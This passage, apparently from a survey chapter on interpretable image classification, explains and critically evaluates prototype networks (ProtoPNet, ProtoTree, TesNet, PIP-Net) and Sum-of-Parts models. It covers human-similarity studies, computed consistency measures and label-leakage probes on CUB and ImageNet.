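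In an example from Chen and colleagues, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker in a photograph matched a prototype of a woodpecker's head with a similarity of 6.499, and the bird's wing matched a wing prototype with a similarity of 4.392. In a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, the head prototype for that species scored 3.954, while the one for the similar Brewer's sparrow scored 1.447.

To show where a prototype matches, Chen and colleagues enlarge the grid of 49 similarities to the size of the image and draw the smallest rectangle around the 5% of pixels with the highest similarity. The rectangle can mislead because, as with class activation maps, a position's feature vector can depend on much more of the image than the rectangle covers. The enlarged similarity map can also mislead. Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024) point out in *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* that it can colour areas that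 contribute nothing to the logit, because only the best position enters the sum.

### How a prototype gets its picture

Training has three stages. In the first, the backbone and the prototypes learn together while the weights stay fixed at 1 for a class's own prototypes and −0.5 for all others. The objective is

classification error + *λ*₁ × cluster cost + *λ*₂ × separation cost

The cluster cost is the squared distance from an image's closest feature vector to the closest prototype of its own class, averaged over the training images. The separation cost is the negative of the same average, computed with prototypes of other classes. Together they pull each image towards at least one prototype of its class and push it away from prototypes of other classes. The objective doesn't include any measure of how the patches look to a person.

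At the end of this stage, a prototype is only a list of numbers. The second stage, projection, replaces it with the nearest feature vector from any training image of the same class. The prototype then corresponds exactly to a position in a real photograph, so Chen and colleagues can show the patch at that position as its picture.

Moving the prototypes could change the predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction does not change if the prototypes move only a little and the two highest logits are far enough apart. With *m* prototypes per class, the required gap is 2*m* log [(1 + *δ*)(2 − *δ*)], where *δ* lies between 0 and 1 and limits the movement. The bracketed product is always greater than 2, so with ten prototypes per class the gap has to exceed 13.9. That is more than twice the score of the woodpecker's head, so the proof covers only very confident predictions.

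The third stage adjusts the weights, with a penalty that pushes negative weights towards zero, because Chen and colleagues wanted few explanations of the form "this is a beagle because it doesn't look like a basset". On cropped CUB images, ProtoPNet's accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points below that of an ordinary network with the same backbone, and it was higher with two of the six backbones.

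The survey *This looks like what?* (2025) lists three reasons researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable: the last layer is a simple linear model, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first two follow from the model's design. The third is a claim about what people can see, and Chen and colleagues supported it with examples. They report that the patches closest to a prototype generally show the same thing, such as the heads of black-footed albatrosses or the yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers.

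### A tree of matches, and a sum split after training

ProtoTree keeps the prototypes but replaces the sum with a decision tree that has one prototype at each branching point. If the best match in the image scores above a threshold, the model treats the prototype as present and follows one branch. Otherwise it follows the other. It continues until it reaches an end point, which stands for a class. The CUB version that Kim and colleagues tested in HIVE has 511 branching points and needs at most ten steps.

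ProtoTree's explanation resembles an identification key in a field guide, and the absence of a part can count as evidence. However, it doesn't give each part a contribution that a person could compare with the others, and one wrong match near the top sends the image into the wrong half of the tree. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, note that the original model sends each image down both branches with different weights. According to the ProtoTree paper, converting the model to strict yes-or-no choices does not reduce accuracy.

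Tan and colleagues start from a classifier that someone has already trained. Many such classifiers average the feature vectors over all positions and multiply the average by a weight vector *v* for the class. Tan and colleagues split this vector into a few prototypes:

*v* = *q*₁ + *q*₂ + … + *q*ₖ

The logit then splits into *k* contributions, one per prototype, each with its own heatmap. Every position counts towards the average, so the values in a heatmap add up to that prototype's contribution, which isn't true of ProtoPNet.

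To find the prototypes, they collect the feature vectors from the class's training images and approximate each as a sum of a few basis vectors *p*ᵢ. They allow no negative numbers, so the basis vectors can't cancel each other, and in practice they tend to settle on separate parts such as head, wing and belly. Next they choose multipliers *α*ᵢ that bring the sum of the *α*ᵢ*p*ᵢ as close as possible to *v*. Some remainder *R* is always left over, and they divide it among the prototypes:

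*q*ᵢ = *α*ᵢ*p*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ, where *r*₁ + … + *r*ₖ = *R*

They choose the shares *r*ᵢ so that each one's heatmap resembles that of the basis vector it joins.

Because the split is exact, the classifier's accuracy doesn't change. On ImageNet it stayed at 75.1% with a ResNet-34 backbone, but fell to 65.5% when the same network was converted to a ProtoPNet. Without the remainder, the initial prototypes reached only 16.4% with three per class and 28.4% with ten. Most of what distinguishes the classes is therefore in the remainder, which was not found by looking for parts. A heatmap on a sled dog's head shows where a contribution comes from, but the feature responsible may be something other than "head".

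Tan and colleagues address this concern with a computed measure, the consistency score. This is the share of prototypes that respond to the same body part in different images, based on the body parts marked in CUB. With a ResNet-34 backbone, their method scored 62.3% and ProtoPNet scored 15.1%.

### Distance in feature space and likeness to the eye

Two patches can be close in feature space without looking alike, or look alike without being close. Hoffmann and colleagues made this criticism of ProtoPNet in *This looks like that... does it?* (2021). As Kim and colleagues summarise it, the network's similarity does not correspond to similarity in meaning, and someone could exploit the difference. According to *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025), Hoffmann and colleagues also show that ProtoPNets have trouble with image compression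 artefacts and with adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to mislead a model. The 2025 paper notes that Hoffmann and colleagues wanted to raise awareness of these problems and did not reject prototype networks as such.

Even when a person can see that two patches are alike, the pictures don't show which features make them so. A bird's head may match a prototype because of its colour, its outline or the texture of its feathers. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a second explanation to each prototype learned by ProtoPNet, to show why the model scores the two patches as similar.

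Kim and colleagues tested whether people see the same likeness as the model by asking 50 online workers in each study to rate how similar each prototype was to the image region the model had matched it to. For ProtoPNet, they showed workers the pairs and left out most of the technical detail, such as the weights. For ProtoTree, they showed workers the model's decisions up to the last two branching points and let them make the last two themselves.

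The Pearson correlation between the workers' ratings and ProtoTree's similarity scores was 0.06, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship, so the two were practically unrelated. The workers probably had trouble with the matches rather than the tree, since they correctly answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple example tree.

For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues used a different coefficient, Spearman's, which compares ranks instead of values, because the model's scores are not on a common scale across images. Suppose that three matches score 6, 5 and 4 in one photograph and 3, 2 and 1 in another, and that a viewer rates them 4, 3 and 2 both times. The ratings and scores put the matches in the same order within each photograph, but the Pearson correlation over all six matches is only 0.48.

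The correlation was −0.25 in one of the two experiments with ProtoPNet and −0.52 in the other. Taken at face value, the matches that the model scored higher looked less alike to people. But neither correlation was statistically significant, with *p*-values of 0.49 and 0.12. (A *p*-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if there is no real relation.) These *p*-values are consistent with a sample of ten pairs of numbers, which fits the ten prototypes in each explanation. With ten pairs, only a correlation stronger than about 0.63 in either direction counts as significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relation. The ProtoPNet results don't support the claim that people see what the model scores, but they are weaker evidence against it than the ProtoTree result.

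### Good prototypes, poor matches

Davoodi and colleagues, who consider fine-grained ratings unreliable, let people choose between pairs instead. They trained seven methods on CUB, on Stanford Cars and on seven groups of cats and dogs from ImageNet. Besides ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, they included four relatives of ProtoPNet:

- TesNet requires the prototypes of a class to be at right angles to each other in feature space, so that they capture different things.
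- ProtoPool shares its prototypes between classes.
- Deformable ProtoPNet allows the pieces of a prototype to shift position.
- SPARROW adds training terms that keep the prototypes distinct and narrow.

The seventh method, ACE, served as a baseline. It cuts images into segments and groups those that a trained network represents similarly, but it is not a classifier.

They also drew an outline around the strongly activated area instead of using ProtoPNet's rectangle, because in some cases the rectangle included a large part of the bird while the heatmap lay on small patches of background.

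In the first experiment, online workers saw two prototypes from different methods and chose the better one. The instructions told them to imagine someone pointing at the marked region and saying "This is an image of a bird because of this part". In the second experiment, they saw two pairs, each with a prototype and its match in a new image, and chose the pair whose regions were closer in concept. Davoodi and colleagues repeated both experiments with new images and added the answers "Both" and "None", because a forced choice shows which method is better but not whether either is any good. Workers first had to pass a qualification test without a mistake, and two of every ten tasks checked their attention. Across the four experiments, workers judged about 5,500 comparisons.

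The table gives the results as percentages. The columns headed "chosen" come from the forced choices, and the other two come from the experiments with "Both" and "None".

| Method | Prototype chosen | Prototype acceptable | Match chosen | Match similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 73.3 | 95.2 | 71.9 | 43.0 |
| ProtoTree | 63.6 | 89.6 | 51.9 | 35.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 51.7 | 65.5 | 64.5 | 40.4 |
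| ProtoPool | 47.4 | 61.1 | 48.3 | 31.7 |
| SPARROW | 38.7 | 51.8 | 43.9 | 36.7 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 38.0 | 60.3 | 46.1 | 35.0 |
| ACE | 37.6 | 53.3 | 22.6 | 30.6 |

TesNet came first in every column. Workers accepted nearly all of its prototypes but found fewer than half of its matches similar. The choice of method greatly affected the quality of the prototypes, but it changed the share of similar matches by only about 12 percentage points. Among ProtoPNet's successors, only TesNet produced better matches than the original. The experiment used the prototypes that mattered most for each decision, so unimportant terms of the sum can't explain the low figures.

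The wording may have lowered the figures in the last column somewhat. Workers still had to pick the pair that was closer "than the other pair", so someone who found both pairs passable may have chosen only the better one. But the same could have happened with the prototypes, where TesNet reached 95%.

A model can have good prototypes but match them poorly. ProtoTree's prototypes came second, with almost 90% acceptable, but workers found only 35% of its matches similar. A prototype can clearly show a bird's head while the model's nearest match in another photograph is on a wing or a branch.

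The high figures for prototypes also come from a fairly easy task. Workers judged whether a region showed an identifying part of a bird, not whether it identified the species.

In a last experiment, workers saw the ten strongest prototypes for an image and guessed which class the model had chosen. They were right 96.0% of the time for ProtoPNet, 92.9% for TesNet and 48.8% for ProtoPool. Each prototype came with its class number and a percentage for its strength, so a worker could find the answer by seeing which number came up most often near the top, without looking at the birds. ProtoPool did badly because Davoodi and colleagues listed three classes for each of its prototypes. The result shows that people can follow the sum when its terms carry class labels, but not that they see the likenesses.

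The study used only images for which the ten strongest prototypes were enough for the model to reach the same decision. For ProtoPool on CUB, this was true of only 12% of decisions, and keeping 100 of its 202 prototypes preserved only 39%.

Davoodi and colleagues attribute the poor matches to what the training rewards. A classifier only has to place an image closer to a prototype of the right class than to those of the wrong classes, and it can do that even when nothing in the image looks much like any prototype. With a single prototype per group, TesNet reached about 88% accuracy on the seven groups of cats and dogs. This shorter sum was easier to read and almost as accurate as a longer one, but the matches now looked very unlike the prototypes.

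### Repairs

One way to improve a prototype is to let users change it. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) starts from PIP-Net, which shows the ten training patches that activate a prototype most strongly. Sometimes these patches mix two things, such as heads and wings. The paper's method, YoursProtoP, lets a user decide where to divide such mixtures, whereas MonoQPM divides them according to distinctions inside the network.

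The user sorts the patches into concept A, concept B and "something else". The method then copies the prototype's detector along with its weights, trains one copy to respond to A and the other to B, and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Finally, it resets the weights of the two new prototypes and trains them briefly.

Michalski and colleagues tested it with 54 people, 18 each for CUB, Stanford Cars and a collection of cat and dog breeds. Each participant judged ten prototypes, sorted the patches of those that seemed inconsistent, and said whether the new prototypes were more consistent than the old one. The task took six to ten minutes on average.

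| Dataset | Judged inconsistent before | Judged more consistent after | Agreement between users on sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 91.7% | 88.3% | 89% |
| Stanford Cars | 86.1% | 84.2% | 87% |
| Cats and dogs | 70.6% | 80.4% | 50% |

An algorithm had picked out the ten prototypes that looked most mixed, so the first column does not mean that 90% of PIP-Net's prototypes are inconsistent. The second column is encouraging, but the participants had just done the sorting and may have wanted to see an improvement. A comparison with a random split would have shown how much of the effect came from the sorting. On cats and dogs, users often disagreed about how to divide the patches. Michalski and colleagues suspect that these prototypes contained more than two concepts.

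They also report purity for CUB, a computed measure of the share of a prototype's patches that show its most common body part. Purity rose from 0.84 to 0.90 for the ten prototypes, with no loss of accuracy. The algorithm sorted the patches in that test, so the result shows that splitting works but not that users' choices improve it. Both tests compared training patches with each other, so they don't show whether a region in a new photograph looks more like the prototype after the split. Davoodi and colleagues' methods did worst on that question.

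Most attempts at repair rely on computed measures alone. Schlinge and colleagues compared ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on 22 such measures, 13 of them new. One group of measures tests for the weakness that Hoffmann and colleagues found. For these, Schlinge and colleagues slightly changed each image's brightness, contrast and colour, added noise, blur and compression, and recorded how much the prototypes' scores and best-matching regions changed. PIP-Net was the most stable, which is unsurprising because its training rewards the network for assigning two altered views of the same image to the same prototype.

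PIP-Net also had the highest accuracy on all four of their datasets, including 74.0% on CUB against 70.2% for ProtoPNet. These figures are lower than in the original papers because Schlinge and colleagues used a common training procedure that was not the best for each model. However, PIP-Net's highlighted regions covered more background than ProtoPNet's, which a viewer might well find less convincing.

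Another of their measures counts the prototypes that respond to an image with at least a tenth of the strongest similarity. For ProtoPNet on CUB the average was 1,348 out of 2,000, compared with 68 for PIP-Net. About 99.3% of ProtoPNet's weights were zero, so roughly 14 prototypes affect each class's logit. Each species' sum is therefore short, but a typical photograph bears some resemblance to two thirds of all the prototypes. A reader who sees that a region resembles a prototype learns little unless they also know how unusual that resemblance is.

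Chen and colleagues proposed removing prototypes whose nearest patches come from several classes, because these usually show background. When Schlinge and colleagues did this, ProtoPNet's accuracy on CUB fell from 70.2% to 69.1%, and the highlighted regions covered about as much background as before. They conclude that the removed prototypes had still contributed significantly. But the fall is smaller than the variation between training runs, and accuracy rose slightly on another dataset.

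Computed measures poorly predict whether people see a likeness. The next table compares five methods' consistency scores from Tan and colleagues with the share of matches that workers in Davoodi and colleagues' study found similar.

| Method | Consistency score | Matches people found similar |
|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 53.3% | 43.0% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9% | 35.0% |
| ProtoPool | 32.4% | 31.7% |
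| ProtoPNet | 15.1% | 40.4% |
| ProtoTree | 10.0% | 35.0% |

TesNet ranks first on both the computed consistency score and people's judgments, but the two rankings below it have little in common. TesNet's consistency score is three and a half times ProtoPNet's, yet people judged its matches only slightly better. The comparison is rough, because the scores come from birds and a ResNet-34 backbone, while the workers also judged cars, cats and dogs, with a smaller backbone. Still, doubling a method's consistency score would not be enough to show that people would see more of its likenesses.

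If matches look different to people because training rewards only the separation of classes, then learning the prototypes without class labels might help. *ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) tests this on electrocardiograms, which are traces of the heart's electrical activity. Its network first learns a set of prototypes from unlabelled recordings by treating two recordings from the same patient as similar. It then assigns prototypes to labels and projects each onto a real example, as ProtoPNet does. People rated the resulting prototypes and explanations more highly than those learned directly from labels. This result may not carry over to photographs of birds or dogs, because two short stretches of a trace can look alike in far fewer ways than two patches of a photograph.

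## Sum-of-Parts: groups of patches learned from class labels

With a prototype explanation, the viewer has to compare a region of the picture with a patch from another photograph, and people often fail to see the likeness. Sum-of-Parts (SOP), a method by You and colleagues, needs no second photograph. Each term in its sum is the score that an ordinary classifier gives a class when given only a fifth of the picture. A module learns from class labels alone which patches to put in each fifth, so nobody has to outline parts such as heads or flanks.

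In *Sum-of-Parts Models*, You, Qu and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of crediting a prediction to groups of features instead of single ones. Their argument for groups starts from a problem that no way of assigning contributions to single features can solve.

### Why single features fail

Suppose a target is 1 when two features are both present and 0 otherwise. For example, a picture might count as "bicycle" only if it shows wheels and a frame. An explanation that treats the features separately gives a contribution *a* to the wheels and *b* to the frame.

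You and colleagues judge such an explanation by its total insertion error. For every subset of the features, they insert only that subset into a blank input and compare the change in the target with the sum of the inserted features' contributions. Two features have four subsets. The empty one causes no error. Wheels alone leave the target at 0 while the explanation adds *a*, an error of |*a*|, and the frame alone causes an error of |*b*|. With both present the target is 1 and the explanation gives *a* + *b*. The total is

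|*a*| + |*b*| + |1 − *a* − *b*| ≥ |*a* + *b* + (1 − *a* − *b*)| = 1

because the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values. Setting *a* and *b* to ½ gets the full picture right but each single feature wrong by ½. Setting both to 0 gets the single features right and the full picture wrong by 1.

A group that contains both the wheels and the frame removes the error. It contributes 1 only when both are present, so the explanation is correct for all four subsets.

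Deletion error applies the same test to removing features. Removing the wheels lowers the target from 1 to 0, and so does removing the frame, which suggests that each contributes 1. But removing both also lowers it by 1, not 2. The smallest possible total error is again 1 with separate contributions and 0 with one group.

### The lower bound and the result for groups

For a target that is 1 only if all *d* features are present, the total insertion error never has to exceed 1, because contributions of zero are wrong only for the full set. But the smallest total deletion error grows as *d* increases, from 1 with two features to 2 with three and 5 with four. The curve that You and colleagues fitted gives about 185,000 with twenty.

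To get a growing insertion error, they use a sum of two products that share features. They divide the features into three sets of equal size, *S*₁, *S*₂ and *S*₃, and define

*p*(*x*) = (product of all features in *S*₁ and *S*₂) + (product of all features in *S*₂ and *S*₃)

Their theorem gives a lower bound on the total insertion error of any explanation that uses single features. In slightly simplified notation, it is

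total insertion error ≥ Σ *u*(*S*) *c*(*S*)

The sum runs over all subsets *S*, and *c*(*S*) is the value of the target when only *S* is present. Each *u*(*S*) can be anything between −1 and 1, as long as, for each feature, the values for the subsets containing it add up to zero. This condition makes the features' contributions cancel out, so the bound holds whatever those contributions are. In the bicycle example, *u* can be −1 for the wheels alone, −1 for the frame alone and 1 for both. The target is 1 only for both, so the bound is 1, as before.

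You and colleagues computed the best bounds for up to 20 features and found that a rising exponential curve fits them. They present exponential growth as a conjecture in the paper but as a theorem on a workshop poster.

The totals also make the errors look worse than they are, because the number of subsets doubles with every added feature. For *p* with 18 features, contributions of zero give a total insertion error of 128, which averages about 0.0005 over 262,144 subsets. The deletion result is more serious, because a total of 185,000 over about a million subsets averages 0.18 for a target that never exceeds 1.

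Groups can bring both errors to zero. You et al. prove that if the target is a polynomial whose terms involve *m* different sets of features, a model with at most *m* groups can match it exactly under every insertion and deletion. For *p*, the two groups are *S*₁ ∪ *S*₂ and *S*₂ ∪ *S*₃, each with a contribution of 1.

The theorem proves that suitable groups exist, but not that training will find them or that a photograph's label is a short sum of products. In the proof, a group contributes nothing unless all its features are present, whereas a real classifier may give half a beagle's head a fairly high score. The theorem is a reason to use several groups and let their shapes vary. You et al. believe that earlier models lost accuracy because each lacked one of these two properties. BagNet has many groups, but they are fixed squares that can't join distant patches. FRESH, a method for text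 that they adapted to images, can pick patches from anywhere but uses a single group.

### From a photograph to a logit

SOP builds on a classifier that someone has already trained and leaves its numbers unchanged. For the ImageNet experiments, this backbone is a vision transformer that divides a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches. The method has six steps:

1. A copy of most of the backbone turns each patch into a list of features. These already reflect the rest of the photograph as well as the patch itself.
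2. An attention module compares the patches with each other. For a given patch, it produces 196 numbers that add up to 1 and measure how strongly each patch in the image goes with it. SOP does this for up to 20 patches, spaced evenly.
3. For each of these 20, SOP keeps the top 20% of patches, which is 39, and treats them as a group. Groups can overlap.
4. The frozen backbone receives the photograph once per group, with everything outside the group set to black, and returns a score *y*ᵢ for every class.
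5. A second attention module compares the backbone's features for each masked photograph with the class's weight vector from the backbone's last layer. From this it computes a weight *c*ᵢ for each group.
6. The class logit is *c*₁*y*₁ + … + *c*ₘ*y*ₘ.

The masks contain only ones and zeros. If a mask dimmed the patches outside a group, the backbone could still use information from them, and the explanation would be wrong about which patches the backbone had used. On photographs, You and colleagues also blur over neighbouring patches so that the groups are more often connected regions.

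The fixed 20% is a simplification, since a castle may need more of the picture than a cassette tape. *From Pixels to Perception* (Vandenhirtz and Vogt, 2025) describes another classifier that selects groups of pixels, but it also adjusts how many pixels it selects for each image.

The weights come from a function called sparsemax, which usually gives most groups a weight of exactly zero. It subtracts the same number from every raw score, replaces negative results with zero, and chooses the number so that the remaining weights add up to 1. If three groups have raw scores of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.3, it subtracts 0.55 and returns weights of 0.65, 0.35 and 0. Softmax, the more common choice, would return about 0.47, 0.34 and 0.19, so the viewer would have to look at all three groups.

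Because the weights add up to 1, the logit is a weighted average of the group scores. Two groups that each score 9 for "beagle" give a logit of 9, and a third group with the same score would not raise it. The products in the theorem are summed rather than averaged.

Each class has its own weights, but all classes use the same 20 groups. The explanations for "beagle" and "basset" can therefore differ only in which groups they use and how much each contributes.

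### Learning through a hard mask

Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how the error changes when a number inside the network changes slightly. A mask of ones and zeros blocks gradients because a slight change in attention usually leaves the same 39 patches at the top, so the mask and the backbone's score stay the same. With a gradient of zero, the attention module would never learn which patches to choose.

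You and colleagues get around this by multiplying each term by an extra factor during training:

*λ*ᵢ = (total attention on the selected patches) − (total attention on all other patches)

The factor *λ* lies between −1 and 1 and changes smoothly with the attention. Suppose the selected patches of one group hold 0.7 of the attention, so *λ* is 0.4. With a weight of 0.5 for both classes and scores of 9 for "beagle" and 6 for "basset", the group adds 1.8 to the first logit and 1.2 to the second. If the selected patches held 0.8 of the attention, *λ* would be 0.6 and the group would add 2.7 and 1.8, raising its support for "beagle" over "basset" from 0.6 to 0.9.

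If the photograph shows a beagle, training therefore increases the attention on this group's patches. If it shows a basset, training moves attention to patches outside the group. Eventually some of those patches enter the top 20%, and the group changes.

This signal is coarse because the selected patches affect *λ* only through their total attention. It can indicate that a group helped, but not which of its 39 patches did.

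The paper's algorithm leaves *λ* out of the final prediction, but a formula in the appendix includes it. If the prediction does include *λ*, a group's actual weight is *λ*ᵢ*c*ᵢ, and the explanation has to list that product to be exact.

### Two breeds, almost the same regions

The following table uses invented numbers to apply the sum to a photograph of a beagle. The head covers 20 patches, the ears 19, the chest 19 and the flank 20, so each of the three groups has 39 patches.

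| Group | Weight for beagle | Score for beagle | Contribution to beagle | Weight for basset | Score for basset | Contribution to basset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head and ears | 0.6 | 9.0 | 5.4 | 0.5 | 8.8 | 4.4 |
| Head and chest | 0.4 | 8.0 | 3.2 | 0 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Ears and flank | 0 | 7.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 8.2 | 4.1 |
| Logit | | | 8.6 | | | 8.5 |

The model scores "beagle" 0.1 higher than "basset", or a probability of about 52% if these are the only two classes. The explanation for "beagle" highlights the head, ears and chest, and the one for "basset" highlights the head, ears and flank. Of the 78 patches in either explanation, 39 are in both. A viewer who saw only the highlighted regions would have little basis for choosing between the two breeds.

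The contributions are also hard to compare across classes. The group with the head and ears contributes 1.0 more to "beagle" than to "basset", mostly because the weights differ. The backbone's scores for that group differ by only 0.2. If "basset" used the "beagle" weights, its logit would be about 8.3 and "beagle" would win by 0.3. If "beagle" used the "basset" weights, its logit would be 8.0 and "basset" would win by 0.5. The module that sets the weights can therefore determine the label even though it does not itself detect differences between the breeds.

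Near-ties also occur in practice. A blog post by You and colleagues on the 2023 version shows a photograph of a goldfish in which the strongest group contributes 0.3398 to "hen". Two other groups, which together show most of the fish's body, contribute 0.185 and 0.1554 to "goldfish", for a total of 0.3404, so "goldfish" comes out ahead by 0.0006. Someone who saw only the strongest group would see the evidence for "hen".

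### Results on ImageNet-S

Weiqiu You and colleagues tested SOP on ImageNet-S with one photograph per class. They mainly compared it with heatmap methods that they had converted into classifiers. For each method, they kept the 20% of patches that the heatmap ranked highest, blacked out the rest and classified the resulting image with the same frozen backbone.

SHAP and LIME, the two strongest converted methods, fit a simple model to the backbone's responses to altered images. FullGrad computes importance from gradients. In the table, lower is better for error and deletion score, and higher is better for the other two columns.

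| Method | Error | Overlap with object | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone, whole image | 0.097 | – | – | – |
| SOP | 0.267 | 0.630 | 0.930 | 0.109 |
| SHAP, converted | 0.306 | 0.391 | 0.878 | 0.421 |
| LIME, converted | 0.327 | 0.360 | 0.859 | 0.476 |
| FullGrad, converted | 0.448 | 0.511 | 0.805 | 0.430 |
| BagNet | 0.501 | 0.314 | 0.626 | 0.595 |
| FRESH | 0.537 | 0.464 | 0.759 | 0.417 |
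| RISE, converted | 0.732 | 0.131 | 0.635 | 0.708 |

SOP has the lowest error of the self-explaining methods, but its error is almost three times that of the backbone it is built from. Its lead over SHAP is small. The paper reports an error of 0.267 ± 0.017 for SOP and 0.306 ± 0.027 for SHAP, and these ranges just overlap.

The comparison also favours SOP because a converted method gives the backbone only one fifth of the photograph, while SOP can give it up to 20 different fifths. When You and colleagues trained SOP with 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 groups, the gains levelled off at five, and the error with two groups was 6 percentage points higher than with five. If five groups do about as well as twenty, the error with two is about 0.33, slightly worse than SHAP's with one. Much of SOP's advantage may therefore come from using more of the photograph, since five groups that didn't overlap would cover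 practically all of it.

You and colleagues gave the methods equal computation where they could. SOP runs the backbone 20 times per image, and SHAP, LIME and RISE also got 20 runs. This puts RISE at a disadvantage, because it has to average over many random masks to get a clear heatmap. BagNet and FRESH are also weaker here than they might be. BagNet uses its own older type of network instead of the vision transformer. FRESH normally trains a second network to process the selected parts, but You and colleagues passed them to the frozen backbone.

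The overlap of 0.630 is the clearest result in SOP's favour, since the next-best method reaches 0.511. SOP's training used no object outlines, so its groups came to cover objects because objects help predict the label. The blurring probably helps too, because it favours compact regions and most objects are compact. You and colleagues show SOP's groups for the beagle and for pictures of a tench, a grocery store, a cassette player and a castle, and judge them more coherent than the other methods' groups.

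For insertion and deletion, they adapted the usual tests, which add or remove one pixel at a time. A group has no obvious internal order, so they grew or shrank all the groups together, in steps of 10% of the image. SOP scored best on both tests when they filled the hidden area with black. With a random colour from the image instead, SOP's lead in insertion almost disappeared, at 0.910 to SHAP's 0.909. Its deletion score hardly changed, at 0.106, and the next best was BagNet's, at 0.228.

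Deletion scores also need careful reading because an inaccurate model can score well. With black filling, the second-best score, 0.210, belongs to XDNN, which mislabels 87% of the photographs. Another objection, from You and colleagues, is that the test rewards models that use few features. In a picture of several flowers, a model that uses only one loses all its confidence when that flower is removed, while a model that averages over all of them loses only a little.

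They also varied the size of the groups after training. When each group kept less than 20% of the image, SOP's error rose more slowly than that of the other methods.

Explanations of this kind might help show why a model makes mistakes. When SOP labelled a photograph correctly, on average 64.9% of the area in its groups lay on the object, compared with 57.3% when it was wrong. You et al. suggest that relying on the object helps the model avoid misleading backgrounds. Object size could produce the same pattern, because a small object is harder to classify and also fills less of a group. The two averages are too close for this percentage to identify individual mistakes. The other methods showed a similar gap.

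None of these measurements involves human viewers, but You and colleagues also ran a test in which people chose among the explanations for four classes.

Together with cosmologists, You and colleagues also applied the method to a network that estimates two properties of the universe from simulated maps of matter: the average density, Ωₘ, and how unevenly matter is spread, σ₈. Groups that showed voids, large areas with little matter, accounted for 50.7% of the Ωₘ estimate on average and 41.5% of the σ₈ estimate. For clusters, where matter is dense, the figures were 34.0% and 28.5%. In the blog post on the 2023 version, clusters had higher weights for σ₈ than for Ωₘ, the opposite of the later result. The weights describe a particular trained model, and learning something about the universe requires more than one such model.

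### What "faithful by construction" covers

SOP's contributions add up to its logit exactly, as in every self-attributing network. You et al. confirm this by measuring fidelity, which compares the model's probabilities with those computed from the summed contributions. SOP scored a perfect 0, while SHAP's unconverted heatmaps scored 0.015 and LIME's scored 3.866.

The explanation is exact for SOP but not for the backbone. Given the two error rates, SOP must mislabel at least 17% of the photographs that the backbone labels correctly. A person therefore can't rely on SOP's groups to learn why the backbone labeled a photograph "beagle".

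Each term also comes from an opaque network, so the explanation doesn't divide the head and ears' score of 9.0 among their 39 patches. Groups can represent combinations that single features can't, but the backbone handles those combinations internally, and the explanation doesn't show how. Larger groups leave more unexplained. A single group covering the whole photograph would match the backbone's accuracy and have perfect fidelity, but it would explain nothing. The backbone also has to score pictures that are four-fifths black, which can distort the result.

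Once SOP has fixed a group, nothing outside it affects that group's score. But the module that chooses the groups takes in features of the whole photograph, computed by a copy of most of the backbone, so it may already have most of the information needed to identify the object.

BagNet often recognised a tench by the fingers of the angler holding it. SOP's module could also use the fingers to recognise the tench, then select a patch of scales that the backbone labels "tench". The explanation would show the scales and list their contribution correctly. No group would include the fingers, even though the module might have chosen different patches without them.

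In an extreme case, the shape of the mask could encode the label. There are far more ways to choose 39 patches out of 196 than there are classes, so the module could in principle use a different pattern for each class. This is less likely than if the module and backbone were trained together, because the backbone is frozen and can't learn to decode the patterns. But the module can still learn which masks happen to make the backbone more likely to predict a given label.

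### Testing the masks for leaked labels

You et al. tested whether the masks reveal the label by training separate models, called probes, to predict the class from the mask alone, without any of the photograph's pixels. With 1,000 classes, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.10%. They used three kinds of probe: a convolutional network (CNN), which applies the same small filters everywhere in the mask; a linear model, which has a separate weight for each position; and a vision transformer. The table gives the probes' accuracy in per cent for SOP and six of the twelve other methods tested.

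| Source of the masks | CNN probe | Linear probe | Vision transformer probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOP | 0.10 | 2.62 | 0.07 |
| SHAP, converted | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| LIME, converted | 0.10 | 2.58 | 0.13 |
| BagNet | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| FRESH | 2.55 | 3.61 | 0.08 |
| AGI, converted | 10.66 | 3.06 | 0.08 |
| FullGrad, converted | 13.40 | 2.95 | 0.16 |

The paper's main text reports the CNN result and concludes that SOP's groups don't leak the label. The CNN was at chance on SOP's masks, but it reached 13.40% on FullGrad's masks and 10.66% on those of AGI, another gradient-based method.

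The linear probe, however, reached 2.62%, about 26 times the chance level, so SOP's masks do contain some information about the class. The CNN may have missed this information because it detects local shapes, while the linear model can use the group's position in the picture. You et al. remark that the linear probe doesn't distinguish between methods, and most of its results do lie between 2% and 4%. But it stayed at 0.15% for SHAP and BagNet, which shows that masks can contain much less information about the class than SOP's do.

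The vision transformer stayed near chance even on the FullGrad masks, from which the CNN correctly predicted more than an eighth of the labels. It evidently failed to learn from masks at all, so its 0.07% accuracy on the SOP masks is not evidence that they lack information about the label.

Still, the leak is too small to account for much of SOP's accuracy. A probe gets 2.62% of the labels right from the masks, while SOP labels about 73% of the photographs correctly. Some leakage is also harmless. For example, a mask that follows the outline of a castle reveals the label because it highlights the right object.

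The probes can't detect the problem with the tench, because a mask with an ordinary shape can still depend on fingers outside it. A more direct test would keep a group's pixels, replace the rest of the photograph, and check whether the module still selects the same group.

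## Parts that are enough for the model but not for a person

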